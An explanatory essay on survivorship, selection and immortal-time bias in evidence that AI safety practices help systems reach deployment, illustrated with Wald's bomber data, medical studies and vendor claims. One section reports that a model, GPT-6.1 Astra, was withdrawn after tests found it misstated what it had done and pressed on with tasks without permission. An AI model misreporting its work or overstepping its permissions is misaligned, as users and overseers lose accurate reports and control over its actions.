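# Survivorship bias in evidence that safety practices help AI systems reach deployment

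## The claim, the missing projects and the question to ask

Many companies, consultancies and governments claim that safety practices help AI systems reach deployment, and some say they also get there faster. A safety practice is anything done to reduce harm from an AI system, such as pre-release testing, an outside audit, limits on access, or monitoring once the system runs. The claim matters for budgets and rules. If it's true, even a manager who cares only about shipping has a reason to pay for safety work.

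The claim is hard to check because deployed projects, meaning those whose systems came into real use by their intended users, leave much more evidence than abandoned ones. Published claims about governance and deployment therefore rest mostly on deployed projects. A company can ask a successful team whether testing helped more easily than it can ask one that broke up two years ago when its project was abandoned.

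Statisticians call the resulting error survivorship bias. It comes from studying only the cases that passed a selection, when passing is related to the thing under study. If safety practices were unrelated to which projects survive, the survivors would use them about as often as other projects do, and studying only survivors would do little harm. But the claim is about whether the two are related, so nobody can assume that they aren't.

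### Wald's aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American bombers return with many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so officers want to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, tells them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there did not return.

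In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman went through the sources and found very little support for the best parts of the Wald story. He had Wald's technical memoranda and two vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, neither of which names Wald. Casselman softened his verdict in a postscript after a reader pointed him to another note by Wallis, which confirms that the military leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits and that Wald worked on the problem. There is still no witness to the scene in which Wald corrects the officers. Casselman also writes that Wald said nothing about what the military should do, which goes a little too far, since Wald ended his last memorandum by noting that such results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor".

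The memoranda, which appeared in print as Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), are more useful here than the legend, because Wald spelled out what he needed to know. One of his hypothetical examples starts with 400 planes, of which 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Assume that enemy hits cause every loss, and that a plane survives any single hit with the same probability q, however many it has already taken. A plane then survives two hits with probability q², so the 29 planes that came back with two hits stand for 29/q² planes that took two. Do the same for the other groups, and the total has to equal the 160 planes that didn't come back unhurt:

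68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is a q of about 0.85, so a single hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time.

Wald then estimated how deadly a hit was to each part of the plane. In his example, the engines make up 27% of the exposed area but account for only 19% of the hits on returning planes (39 of 202). The fuselage makes up 35% of the area and has 39% of the hits. Dividing each part's share of hits by its share of area, and multiplying by q, gives the chance of surviving a hit there. An engine hit downs the plane with probability 0.39 and a fuselage hit with probability 0.05. Engine hits were thus about eight times as deadly, even though the returning planes had twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines. The Center for Naval Analyses, which published Wald's memoranda, notes that analysts applied his method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

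Wald knew how many planes had set out. He also knew, or could find out by test firing, how hits would be spread over a plane if no plane were ever lost. People who study AI projects usually lack both kinds of information. Wald showed that the spread of hits can't be worked out from the returning planes alone. If every hit on those planes is in one area, they would look the same whether the enemy never hit the other area or every hit there was fatal.

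Suppose every deployed AI project in a sample had an outside audit. Unaudited projects may never reach deployment, or nearly every project may get an audit, including the ones that fail. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know how many projects started and how many of those were audited.

### Where projects drop out of the record

A never-started project is one that was proposed or considered but never begun. For example, a doctor and a software firm might propose that a hospital use an AI tool to read chest scans, and a committee might turn the proposal down. The only record of the project may be a line in the committee's minutes.

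Suppose the committee says yes instead. The firm spends eight months on development, discovers that the tool fails on images from older scanners, and moves its engineers to other work. This is now a stopped project, meaning one that started but was cancelled before deployment. The evidence for it is in a code repository and a budget, neither of which is public. A project that reaches a pilot, a limited trial in real conditions, is more likely to leave a public record because organisations like to announce pilots, though they are less keen to announce that a pilot did not lead to deployment.

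Once the tool is deployed, the firm has a product page, a customer to name and a reason to write a case study. If the hospital switches the tool off a year later, it becomes a withdrawn system, one taken out of use after deployment, but the case study may well stay online. Someone who collects case studies will then count the failed tool as a success.

The recording probability for a kind of project is the chance that such a project appears in the data. Suppose that half of 100 projects are deployed and half are stopped, and that a database records 45 of the deployed projects and 5 of the stopped ones. Anyone who relies on the database will conclude that 90% of projects reach deployment, when the true figure is 50%. Studies of stopped projects can recover some of the missing ones. A register would prevent much of the loss, because projects enter it at a fixed early point, before anyone knows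 how they will end.

### Comparing projects with and without the practice

With a complete list, the arithmetic is short. These are invented numbers for 400 projects:

| | Deployed | Stopped | Total | Share deployed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the practice | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60% |
| Without the practice | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |

The risk ratio is the share of projects with the practice that were deployed, divided by the share of projects without it that were deployed. Here it is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad. A value above 1 means that projects with the practice reached deployment more often.

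The odds ratio uses odds instead of shares, where odds are the number of deployed projects divided by the number not deployed. With the practice, the odds are 120 to 80, or 1.5. Without it, they are 80 to 120, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is therefore 2.25. In the table, projects with the practice are one and a half times as likely to be deployed, but the odds ratio is easy to misread as "more than twice as likely".

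The odds ratio is useful here because some studies can't produce a risk ratio directly. A case-control study samples projects by outcome, say 100 deployed and 100 stopped, and compares how often each group had used the practice earlier. Because the researcher chose how many deployed projects to include, the share deployed in the sample doesn't estimate the share deployed among all projects, but this kind of sampling doesn't bias the odds ratio. The odds ratio is also convenient when projects are missing, because if the recording probabilities differ across the four cells of the table, the recorded odds ratio equals the true one multiplied by a single number, the selection factor.

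Most published evidence gives only the "Deployed" column. A consultant who surveys deployed projects will find 120 with the practice and 80 without, and can truthfully report that 60% of successful projects used it. Suppose the stopped projects had been 180 with the practice and 20 without. The survey result would still be 60%, but only 40% of the projects with the practice would have reached deployment, against 80% of those without it, a risk ratio of 0.5.

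Even the full table doesn't prove that the practice helped projects reach deployment. The difference could come from a confounder, which is something that affects both the use of a practice and the chance of deployment. Company size is the obvious candidate. Suppose large companies deploy 70% of their projects and small ones 30%, whether or not they use the practice. If 150 of the 200 projects with the practice belong to large companies, and only 50 of the 200 without it do, the totals match the table exactly. The risk ratio is still 1.5, even though the practice has no effect. Looking for missing projects wouldn't fix this, because the table already includes every project.

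### Four claims in one

"Safety practices help AI get deployed" can mean that more projects reach deployment, that they reach it sooner, that systems stay in use longer, or that they do less harm. People often switch between these meanings, but evidence for one may give little support to the others and can even count against them.

Speed is the easiest measure to get wrong. Suppose five simple projects need 6 months each and five hard ones need 18. If all ten ship, the average time to deployment is 12 months. If a test halts the five hard ones, the average falls to 6 months, although no project has moved faster and only half as many have shipped. Any comparison of time to deployment that leaves out projects with no deployment date has this problem.

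A safety practice can also reduce harm while slowing a project down. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring, and it held back some larger training runs for longer. These steps plausibly made harm less likely, but they took time. They may have saved time later by preventing a worse incident, but that would need its own evidence.

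Length of use can mislead in a similar way. Monitoring after deployment finds faults, and some faults lead to withdrawal, so well-monitored systems could be withdrawn sooner than neglected ones while doing less damage. A company whose systems have stayed in service for a long time may just not be looking very hard for faults. But a practice that prevents scandals might keep systems running for years. Whether safety practices lengthen or shorten use is therefore an open question, and a low count of incidents doesn't answer it.

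### What a testable version must fix

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins have a useful method for questions like this, which they call the target trial. Before analysing existing records, the researcher describes the experiment that would answer the question if money and ethics were no obstacle. The researcher then tries to imitate that experiment in the analysis, and every departure from it is a known weakness.

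For AI projects the experiment might go like this. A health ministry takes 400 hospital AI projects on the day each one gets its development budget. It assigns half of them at random to an outside audit before the pilot, while the rest follow the usual procedure. Two years after each project's budget date, the ministry counts how many have a system in real use. Random assignment deals with company size and other confounders, apart from chance differences, and the list of 400 means that a cancelled project still counts. Writing down such a trial forces five decisions:

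- The practice. "Governance" is too vague to assign to anybody. OpenAI names something much more definite in its safety overview for the model GPT-6 Astra: "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This is a test of whether the model behaves as intended, with the power to halt its use inside the company. A test that only produces advice is a different practice and could have a different effect.
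- The eligible projects. The study needs a rule for who is in, and the rule can't depend on how the project ended. Starting from funded projects also leaves out the never-started ones, so if the prospect of an audit puts people off proposing anything, this trial will miss it.
- Time zero, the moment from which every project in the comparison is followed, fixed before its outcome is known. In the example it's the budget date. If the clock for audited projects started at the audit instead, they would get credit for having lasted that long, while the unaudited group would still include every early failure.
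- The outcome, with a deadline. "In real use within two years" can be checked. "Successful" can't.
- The comparison. An audit can be compared with no audit, with an internal review, or with whatever the hospital does now, and a benefit over the first doesn't imply a benefit over the second.

This trial can be useful even if nobody runs it, because a reader can check any published claim against the five decisions and see which ones its authors never made.

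### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

A prominent case from 2026 shows that the outcome leaves a lot of room for interpretation, though it sounds like the simplest of the five. On September 28, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and was worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

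News outlets classified the September decision differently within a day. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) said OpenAI was scrapping the release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that the company would not release the model. But NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. A researcher who builds a dataset from news reports could record the same event as a stopped or a delayed project, depending on which article they found first.

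Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one project. If each model version is a project, GPT-6.1 Astra is a stopped project and GPT-6.2 Astra is a separate, deployed one. Zeff's report fits this reading, since OpenAI said it would turn to the safety of future models and did not say it would repair this one. The original Astra, by contrast, was only delayed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on that earlier model in August but said it would eventually release it. OpenAI later did so.

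If the project is instead the whole product line, meaning the next Astra model for ChatGPT and Codex users, it reached deployment after a delay of roughly a month. A study would then count it as a failure if the cutoff were the end of October, but as a success if the cutoff were the end of December.

Either the version or the product line can be the unit of analysis. The version seems better for the claim that more projects reach deployment, because safety test results apply to a specific version. The product line makes more sense for the claim about speed, because users were waiting for a better model, whatever its version number. Researchers need to choose the unit before they see the outcome. Counting GPT-6.2 Astra as a tested model that shipped, while leaving out GPT-6.1 Astra because it never became a product, is survivorship bias.

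The case is also unusual because it became public. Ray notes that OpenAI confirmed the decision after the newspaper's story. Without that story, outsiders might have seen only a gap in the version numbers. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Publicly known cases are certainly rare, but it is hard to say how often this happens in private.

Stopping a dangerous model is what safety tests are for, so one could object to counting the episode against the practice at all. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI on these grounds, although he objects to a private company making such a decision by itself. The credit looks deserved on the evidence Jain described, but that evidence supports the fourth claim, that the practice reduces harm. The episode is evidence against the first claim, at least for this version, because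 GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have been released in October without the tests. The tests may also have made GPT-6.2 Astra possible, by showing OpenAI what to fix or by sparing it a scandal that would have delayed the next release. One company's history can't settle whether they did, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had skipped them.

A defender of the practice could count correct decisions instead of deployments, so that releasing a safe model and stopping a dangerous one are both successes. That is a reasonable measure, and arguably a better one, but it needs an independent standard of danger. If the company's own decision defines which models were dangerous, every release and every cancellation counts as a success, and the practice can never fail. Someone outside the company would have to judge each model from its test records, without knowing whether it had shipped.

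## Working out which way the missing projects distort the result

When failed projects are missing from the evidence, a useless safety practice can look helpful or harmful, or the comparison can be unaffected. The effect depends on which projects are missing, and a short calculation can determine it.

Suppose companies start 1,000 AI projects, 400 with a safety practice and 600 without, and the practice has no effect on whether a project reaches deployment. In each group, 30% of projects are deployed (120 with the practice and 180 without) and the rest are stopped (280 and 420). The true risk ratio and odds ratio are both 1, so if a database of these projects gives any other value, the error comes from how the database recorded them.

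### The selection factor

Write s for a recording probability, followed by two digits. The first digit is 1 for projects with the practice and 0 for projects without it. The second is 1 for deployed projects and 0 for stopped ones. So s10 is the chance that the database contains a stopped project that used the practice. If the true numbers of projects are a, b, c and d, the database will on average contain these:

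| | Deployed | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the practice | a × s11 | b × s10 |
| Without the practice | c × s01 | d × s00 |

The true odds ratio is a/b divided by c/d, or (a × d)/(b × c). Putting the recorded numbers into the same formula gives

(a × s11 × d × s00) / (b × s10 × c × s01)

which we can rearrange as

recorded odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01)

The last fraction is the selection factor. Epidemiologists use the same rule for people who don't take part in medical studies. *Selection bias and other miscellaneous biases*, a chapter of guidance from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), has the same table with the digits in the opposite order, which doesn't change the factor.

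In principle, dividing the recorded odds ratio by the factor gives the true one, but this requires all four recording probabilities. IARC points out that anyone with the information to calculate them would generally not need the correction. The rule is more useful for working out the direction of an error, which is easier to see if the factor is written as s11/s10 divided by s01/s00. Among projects with the practice, s11/s10 is how many times as likely a deployed project is to be in the database as a stopped one. The ratio s01/s00 is the same comparison for projects without the practice. The recorded odds ratio is wrong only if the two ratios differ.

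Here is what happens to the example population if the database contains every deployed project but only some of the stopped ones:

| Stopped projects recorded | With the practice | Without the practice | Apparent share deployed | Apparent odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% with the practice, 40% without | 120 deployed, 28 stopped | 180 deployed, 168 stopped | 81% against 52% | 4 |
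| 40% with the practice, 10% without | 120 deployed, 112 stopped | 180 deployed, 42 stopped | 52% against 81% | 0.25 |
| 20% in both groups | 120 deployed, 56 stopped | 180 deployed, 84 stopped | 68% against 68% | 1 |

The odds ratio of 4 in the top row comes entirely from which projects were recorded. It would still be persuasive in a report, because the researcher has 496 projects, including 196 failures, and can't be accused of looking only at successes. The numbers can't reveal the error, since a complete list of 496 projects with a practice that really worked could look exactly the same. Collecting more data in the same way would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

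In the bottom row, the database is missing 80% of the failures, but the odds ratio is still correct. The deployment rates are inflated equally in both groups, to 68% instead of 30%. Missing failures bias the odds ratio only if they are recorded at different rates in the two groups. This is also why case-control studies can rely on the odds ratio.

The risk ratio is less robust than the odds ratio. Suppose the practice worked, and 40% of projects that used it reached deployment, compared with 20% of the others. The true risk ratio is 2 and the true odds ratio is about 2.7. If the database again includes every deployed project and 20% of the stopped ones, the apparent deployment rates are 77% and 56%. The odds ratio is still about 2.7, but the risk ratio falls to about 1.4. Someone who compares percentages from a database that is missing failures may underestimate how much a practice helps,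 even when the database includes the same share of stopped projects from both groups.

Whether a project is recorded can also depend on the practice but not on the outcome. Companies that commission audits, for example, might publish more about their successes and failures alike. This doesn't distort the odds ratio either. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* works through such a case with data from a trial in osteoarthritis patients. After recruitment and dropout, the trial had six-month results for 12.3% of the eligible patients in one arm and 16.0% in the other. The odds ratio needs no correction as long as, within each arm, the percentage was the same for patients with high and low pain. IARC likewise notes that a study with a 40% response rate can be almost free of bias, though a low response rate is still a reason to check who is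 missing.

A study of COVID-19 patients shows how much plausible assumptions can change a real result. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, compared two kinds of inhaler among people with chronic lung disease who were hospitalised with COVID-19. Of the 107 patients whose inhalers contained a steroid, 42 died, compared with 50 of the 133 others, an odds ratio of 1.07. But hospitals were under pressure, and some severely ill people were never admitted. Death records identified only those who died, so those who recovered at home remained unobserved.

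Bokern and colleagues tested several assumptions about this hidden group. If the odds of death outside hospital were the same as inside, the odds ratio stayed at 1.07. Doubling the odds outside hospital for steroid users only raised it to 1.28, and halving them for steroid users only lowered it to 0.81. Doubling them for everybody gave 1.08, so a large error common to both groups hardly changed the result. The study was small, so all the results were compatible with no effect, but the assumption about the hidden patients determined which inhaler looked safer.

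### Why recording might be unequal

To guess the direction for AI projects, we have to think about how a particular set of records came into being.

Case studies by companies that sell a safety practice probably overstate its benefit. An audit firm needs a client's permission to write about a project, and a client whose project collapsed has little reason to give it. The firm doesn't control whether projects that failed without an audit become public, and some of them will appear in the news. That makes s10 lower than s00, as in the top row of the table.

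A safety practice that works well can also keep failures out of public records. Suppose an early review finds a fatal flaw in month two, before anyone outside the company has heard of the project. A second project has the same flaw but no review, and the flaw comes to light in a public pilot a year later. Both projects stop, but only the second leaves a public trace. A researcher who relies on public records will miss the first failure and credit the review with a higher rate of deployment, when it saved the company a lot of money and perhaps prevented some harm.

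Other records distort the result in the opposite direction. Safety work produces documents, so an audited project that stops leaves behind an audit report and meeting minutes, while an engineer can abandon an unaudited experiment without writing anything down. A company's internal files will therefore overrepresent stopped projects that used the practice. Press coverage can have the same effect. The public record now includes GPT-6.1 Astra, a tested model that OpenAI dropped, but the press is unlikely to report that a small firm dropped a model it never tested.

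The same practice could therefore look good in an audit firm's case studies and bad in a company's archive, even if it has the same effect on projects in both. If two sources disagree like this, it's worth comparing how they recorded failures before looking for other explanations.

Who agrees to answer can also distort a survey's results. In the Interphone study of mobile phones and brain tumours, almost all groups of phone users seemed to have a lower risk of tumours than non-users. People with under five hours of total call time had an odds ratio of 0.8. One proposed explanation is that people without a phone were less willing to join the healthy comparison group, which made phone use look more common among healthy people than it was.

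Some of the Interphone centres asked people who had refused to take part a few short questions. In the comparison group, 69% of participants were regular phone users, against 56% of the refusers who answered. Among people with tumours, the figures were 66% and 50%. So phone users were more willing to take part whether or not they were ill. Both groups therefore overstate phone use, and these errors partly cancel in the odds ratio. If the researchers had checked only the comparison group, they would have expected a larger bias than the full data suggest.

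A survey on AI governance could be biased in a similar way. A manager at a company with no governance programme may see little point in filling in the questionnaire. If such managers stay away regardless of how their projects ended, their absence doesn't bias the odds ratio. If they stay away mostly when the project stopped, because they then have neither a programme nor a product to talk about, s00 falls and governance looks worse than it is. If managers with a programme don't respond because they are embarrassed by a failed project, s10 falls and governance looks better than it is. Putting a few questions to the people who declined, as in Interphone, would help show which effect is larger.

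### Fast averages and lost projects

Canceling slow projects lowers the average time to deployment, as in the earlier example of ten projects, and it can also distort a comparison between two groups. Suppose a third of the projects with the practice need 6 months, a third need 12 and a third need 18, while all other projects need 10. The company cancels any project unfinished after month 12. An outside audit could plausibly produce this pattern, since it might be quick for a simple system and very slow for one with problems.

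A third of the projects with the practice need 18 months, and the company cancels them before they ship. If it had let them finish, projects with the practice would have averaged 12 months, compared with 10 for projects without it. The ones that do ship took 6 or 12 months, an average of 9, so the practice looks a month faster. The cancellation rule is the same for every project, but it only affects those with the practice because no others run past month 12.

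Swapping the two groups' durations reverses the error. If projects with the practice always take 10 months and the others take 6, 12 or 18, the practice looks a month slower, even though every project that uses it ships and a third of the others don't. In general, a cutoff makes the group with more variable durations look faster than it is, because it removes that group's slow projects and keeps its fast ones.

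A better measure is the share of all started projects that are in use by a given month. In the original version, a third of the projects with the practice are in use by month 6, and none of those without it. By month 10, all of the projects without the practice are in use, but still only a third of those with it. That share rises to two-thirds in month 12 and stays there. So the practice gets some projects deployed sooner and keeps others from deploying at all, which you can't see from an average. A median also works if cancelled projects count as taking longer than any deployed one. It is 12 months with the practice and 10 without.

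### Practices that companies adopt late

Even a complete database of projects can give the wrong answer if the safety practice being studied starts late in a project. Many safety practices do, since outside auditors and testing teams need a nearly finished system to work on. Projects that failed early never reached the audit, so the audited group includes only projects that had already made it past that stage.

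Take 1,000 new projects. Companies cancel 500 of them before month 9. Half of the surviving 500 then adopt the practice, and from that point on it makes no difference, with 60% of adopters and 60% of non-adopters reaching deployment. The result depends on when the counting starts:

| Counting from | Adopters deployed | All others deployed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The start | 150 of 250 (60%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
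| Month 9 | 150 of 250 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |

When projects are counted from the start, adopters are three times as likely to reach deployment. The whole gap comes from the 500 projects cancelled early, which all count as non-adopters because a project cancelled in month 4 can't adopt the practice in month 9.

Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Samy Suissa's *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) defines immortal time as follow-up time when the outcome can't occur because of how the study defines exposure. Here it's the first nine months of every adopting project. Researchers first noticed the problem in the 1970s, in studies of whether heart transplants prolong life, where patients had to survive long enough to receive a heart.

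Suissa's *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (2012) describes an Ontario study that followed 22,620 older patients after they left hospital with chronic lung disease. The study classed the 11,481 who filled a prescription for an inhaled steroid within 90 days as users, and the remaining 11,139 as non-users. Users had a 29% lower death rate over the year, after adjustment for several differences between the groups. But a patient who died in the second week, before filling a prescription, counted as a non-user, while every user had lived long enough to fill one. These definitions therefore created some of the users' advantage, and a larger sample wouldn't have removed it.

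Immortal time bias can create an apparent effect where there is none. In many observational studies, the diabetes drug metformin appeared to lower the risk of cancer. According to *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 (GLP-1) Receptor Agonists and Cancer Prevention* (2025), studies that used methods to avoid this bias found no effect on how often people got cancer.

*Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (2025) classifies the problem as confounding, using the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize lengthens a scientist's life. Scientists must live until the award to count as winners, but the comparison group has no such requirement. For AI projects, the confounder is survival to month 9, which affects both whether a project can adopt the practice and whether it reaches deployment.

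Measuring every project from month 9 removes the bias, but it limits the comparison to projects that lasted nine months. We therefore can't use it to learn whether adopting the practice in month 2 would have prevented some of the 500 early failures. Companies also rarely adopt a practice on the same date. When the dates vary, the usual remedy is to count each project as one without the practice until the day it adopts the practice, and as one with it after that.

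### Risky practices among survivors

In the speed example, a practice looked good because its results varied a lot and a cutoff removed the bad ones. Jerker Denrell made a similar general argument about management in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by watching other organisations, but they can only watch those that still exist, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful ones. Denrell showed that a risky practice can then appear to improve performance even if it is unrelated to performance across all organisations, including those that failed.

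Suppose 100 firms adopt a risky practice that earns them either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and another 100 adopt a cautious one that always earns 50. Both practices earn 50 on average. If firms that earn less than 40 go out of business, about 50 risky firms remain, each earning 100, along with all 100 cautious firms, each earning 50. Someone who studied only the surviving firms would find that the risky practice earns twice as much as the cautious one.

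This matters for safety practices because many of them are cautious. A company that tests a system before release is paying for information that lowers the chance of a disaster. Denrell argued that observing existing organisations will make unreliable, uninformed practices look better than reliable, informed ones. If that holds for AI, studies of surviving companies could understate the value of safety work, because they would include companies that skipped tests and were lucky but might miss those that skipped tests and closed after being sued.

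If survivorship bias works against caution, a survey of successful companies that favours testing would understate the benefit only if it measured how well the survivors perform. Most claims about deployment rest instead on how common the practice is among survivors. In the two-payoff example, the bias in that measure favours caution, since cautious firms make up half of those that started but two-thirds of those that survive.

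Even that depends on how high the bar for success is. Suppose the business press only writes about firms that earn 80 or more. Then every firm it covers uses the risky practice, and caution appears never to succeed. For an AI system, being in use somewhere is a low bar and being a famous product is a high one. A practice that makes results more predictable could help more projects clear the low bar while keeping some from clearing the high one. It could then be common among deployed systems but rare among famous ones, and a researcher who draws examples from the famous ones would be likely to underestimate how common it is.

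Not every safety practice is cautious in this sense. A test that can halt a release makes the results of released systems more predictable, but it also adds a way for a project to end without a release. Which effect matters more depends on how often the test halts projects, and we can't learn that from the surviving projects.

Collecting data on failed projects solves only part of the problem. In an article on Denrell's research, Krakovsky (2004) reports his view that the scarcity of such data is at least half the trouble, and that psychology makes it worse. People describe the same decision as visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it didn't. They can easily describe a long safety review as discipline if the project succeeded and as bureaucracy if it was cancelled. If researchers ask people afterwards whether their project had "good governance", the answer may depend on how the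 project ended. It's safer to ask about a dated event, such as whether an outside auditor had delivered a report by month 6.

Picking the longest survivors can also fail to filter out luck. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, where each firm's performance was its skill plus its luck. On average, half of all new firms were highly skilled. In every period, the worst-performing 10% left and new firms replaced them. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of highly skilled firms rose over time, as expected.

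Denrell and colleagues then gave each firm a single draw of luck that it kept for life, from a distribution with occasional enormous values. The share of skilled firms among the survivors rose at first but later fell back to about half, because after many rounds only firms with extraordinary luck were left, and their luck outweighed any difference in skill. When they instead drew new luck for every firm in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising.

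AI systems can have lifelong luck as well. A hospital might keep a mediocre tool for ten years because its first contract tied the tool to the hospital's records system. So the oldest systems still running aren't necessarily the best evidence on whether safety practices keep systems in use longer. The simulation doesn't show that they are bad evidence in any particular industry, since that depends on how long the luck lasts and how extreme it is. A researcher could check how many of the old systems have had to compete for a renewed contract, because each renewal is something like a new draw of luck.

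### Studying only the practices that caught on

Researchers choose which practices to study as well as which projects, and they usually choose popular practices. Denrell summarises his 2008 paper with Balázs Kovács as showing that studying only widely adopted practices in large, successful industries can produce spurious findings. The two later tested a version of this claim on newspaper data that also included the failures.

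Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, started from research on management fads such as quality circles, groups of workers who meet to solve production problems. Researchers mostly study ideas that were once popular, because the others are hard to find. So Denrell and Kovács counted the yearly mentions of all 662,868 words that first appeared in the New York Times between 1990 and 2006. The list included "iPod" and "Taliban", but only about 3% of the words reached ten mentions in a year.

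They tested whether popularity has momentum, meaning that a word whose mentions have just risen is likely to gain more. Their model also accounted for how often the paper had used the word in the previous two years, how old the word was, and how popular other words were. Across all the words, the coefficient for a recent rise was −0.238, or about 21% fewer mentions in the next year than without the rise. They then kept only the 977 words that looked like fads, with a peak above 54 mentions in a year and a later fall below 7. For these words the coefficient was +0.111, or about 12% more mentions. Studying only the fads would therefore have reversed the result.

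The positive estimate is shaky, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Denrell and Kovács also don't attribute the whole reversal to selection. In their simulations, with a known true effect of 0.10, the same kind of selection raised the estimate only to about 0.12. They suggest that momentum may be real for words that are already popular, because people only notice a trend once something is well known. If so, the 977 words are representative of popular words but misleading about new words in general.

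Researchers studying AI safety practices can make the same choice without noticing. A study of whether audits or red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its faults) help projects reach deployment starts from practices that caught on. Hardly anyone will think to include practices that companies tried for a year and dropped, because those have no vendors or conference sessions. Some of them may have failed because they delayed projects. So even correct estimates for the popular practices wouldn't show that safety practices in general help projects reach deployment, or that the next one a regulator proposes will.

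A researcher could choose the practices more fairly by taking guidance documents from, say, 2020 and studying every practice they recommended, including the ones nobody uses any more.

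## Judging the claims now made for AI governance, testing and assurance

The five decisions behind a target trial also work as a checklist for published claims about safety practices and deployment. Readers can also ask whether the evidence includes stopped projects and who gains from the claim. The claims in this section come from vendors, a research firm, a government and an investor, and they tend to be weak on the same few questions.

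### Twelve times more projects

The most striking numbers are in *State of AI Agents*, published in January 2026 by Databricks, which sells companies a platform for storing data and building AI systems. Databricks found that customers using AI governance put over 12 times more AI projects into production, and that customers using evaluation tools, which test the quality of a system's output, put in nearly 6 times more.

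The figures come from telemetry, usage records the software collects automatically, on more than 20,000 customers between November 2024 and October 2025. Telemetry has an advantage over a survey because it doesn't rely on people's memories or their assessments of their own work. But Databricks doesn't define the comparison group, say how many projects either group started, or mention any adjustment for company size.

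The last two omissions could produce the result by themselves. Suppose one firm starts 60 AI projects, another starts 5, and each deploys 20% of them. The first firm then has 12 projects in production and the second has 1, a twelvefold difference, although a project has the same chance of deployment at both. The difference would also be twelvefold if the first firm deployed 10% of 120 projects and the second deployed one of 2, even though a project at the first firm would be only a fifth as likely to be deployed. Databricks' customers range from startups to most of the Fortune 500, so they probably differ widely in how many projects they start.

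Large firms are also more likely to be counted as users, even if they are no more careful than small ones. Suppose each project team has a 10% chance of trying an evaluation tool that makes no difference, and a single use makes the firm a "user". A firm with 60 projects then has a 99.8% chance of being a user, and a firm with 5 projects has a 41% chance. Databricks refers to companies that "actively" use the tools, so its threshold is presumably higher, but any fixed amount of use is easier for a big firm to reach.

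The claim has also changed as it spread. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) covered the release, and TechTarget's *Good governance key to reducing high AI project failure rate* is an interview with Craig Wiley, who runs AI products at Databricks. The software company Dataiku used the figure on its blog to argue that governance speeds companies up. Their versions differ:

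| Version | Practice | Outcome | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Databricks | AI governance | Projects in production | Not stated |
| SiliconANGLE | Governance tools | Projects in production | The average firm |
| TechTarget | A catalog that manages data and agents | Agents launched | Companies without one |
| Dataiku | Governance tools | Projects in production, then speed | Companies without them |

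The size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison group. If users deploy 12 times as many projects as the average customer, they can't make up more than a twelfth of all customers, because their projects alone would then exceed the total for all customers. If they make up 5%, they deploy more than 28 times as many projects as non-users. Checking the claim therefore requires knowing whether Databricks compared users with the average customer or with non-users.

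Dataiku concludes that companies with robust governance move "roughly an order of magnitude faster". But a count of projects in production doesn't measure speed, since a company with 12 systems may have spent three years on each.

### Which came first

Wiley told SiliconANGLE that governance tends to follow the first wave of adoption. He said organisations begin to worry about it once they have built enough that "it starts to get nerve-wracking". If he's right, having many projects in production leads companies to adopt governance, and the twelvefold gap would appear even if governance had no effect on deployment.

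The product documentation supports this reading. The governance product named in Databricks' report is AI Gateway, whose use grew sevenfold in nine months. Databricks' *Configure AI Gateway on model serving endpoints* explains that customers switch on its features at a model serving endpoint, the address where a running model receives requests. They can do this when they create the endpoint or later, even if it had no such features before. Databricks' *Governance for model serving endpoints (legacy)* lists the features. Some are ordinary safety measures, such as filters for harmful content and personal data. Others split traffic between models or switch to a backup when one fails, and a company with nothing in production has little use for those.

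So a company generally needs a model being served before it can adopt this practice. The problem is close to immortal time bias, because a company whose projects all ended early may never have had anything to attach the gateway to. The match isn't perfect, because Databricks also offers a ready-made endpoint, so a team could switch on the gateway during an experiment. And if the twelvefold figure refers to the data catalog, as Wiley's wording in TechTarget suggests, reverse causation is less certain, because a company can catalogue its data before it deploys anything.

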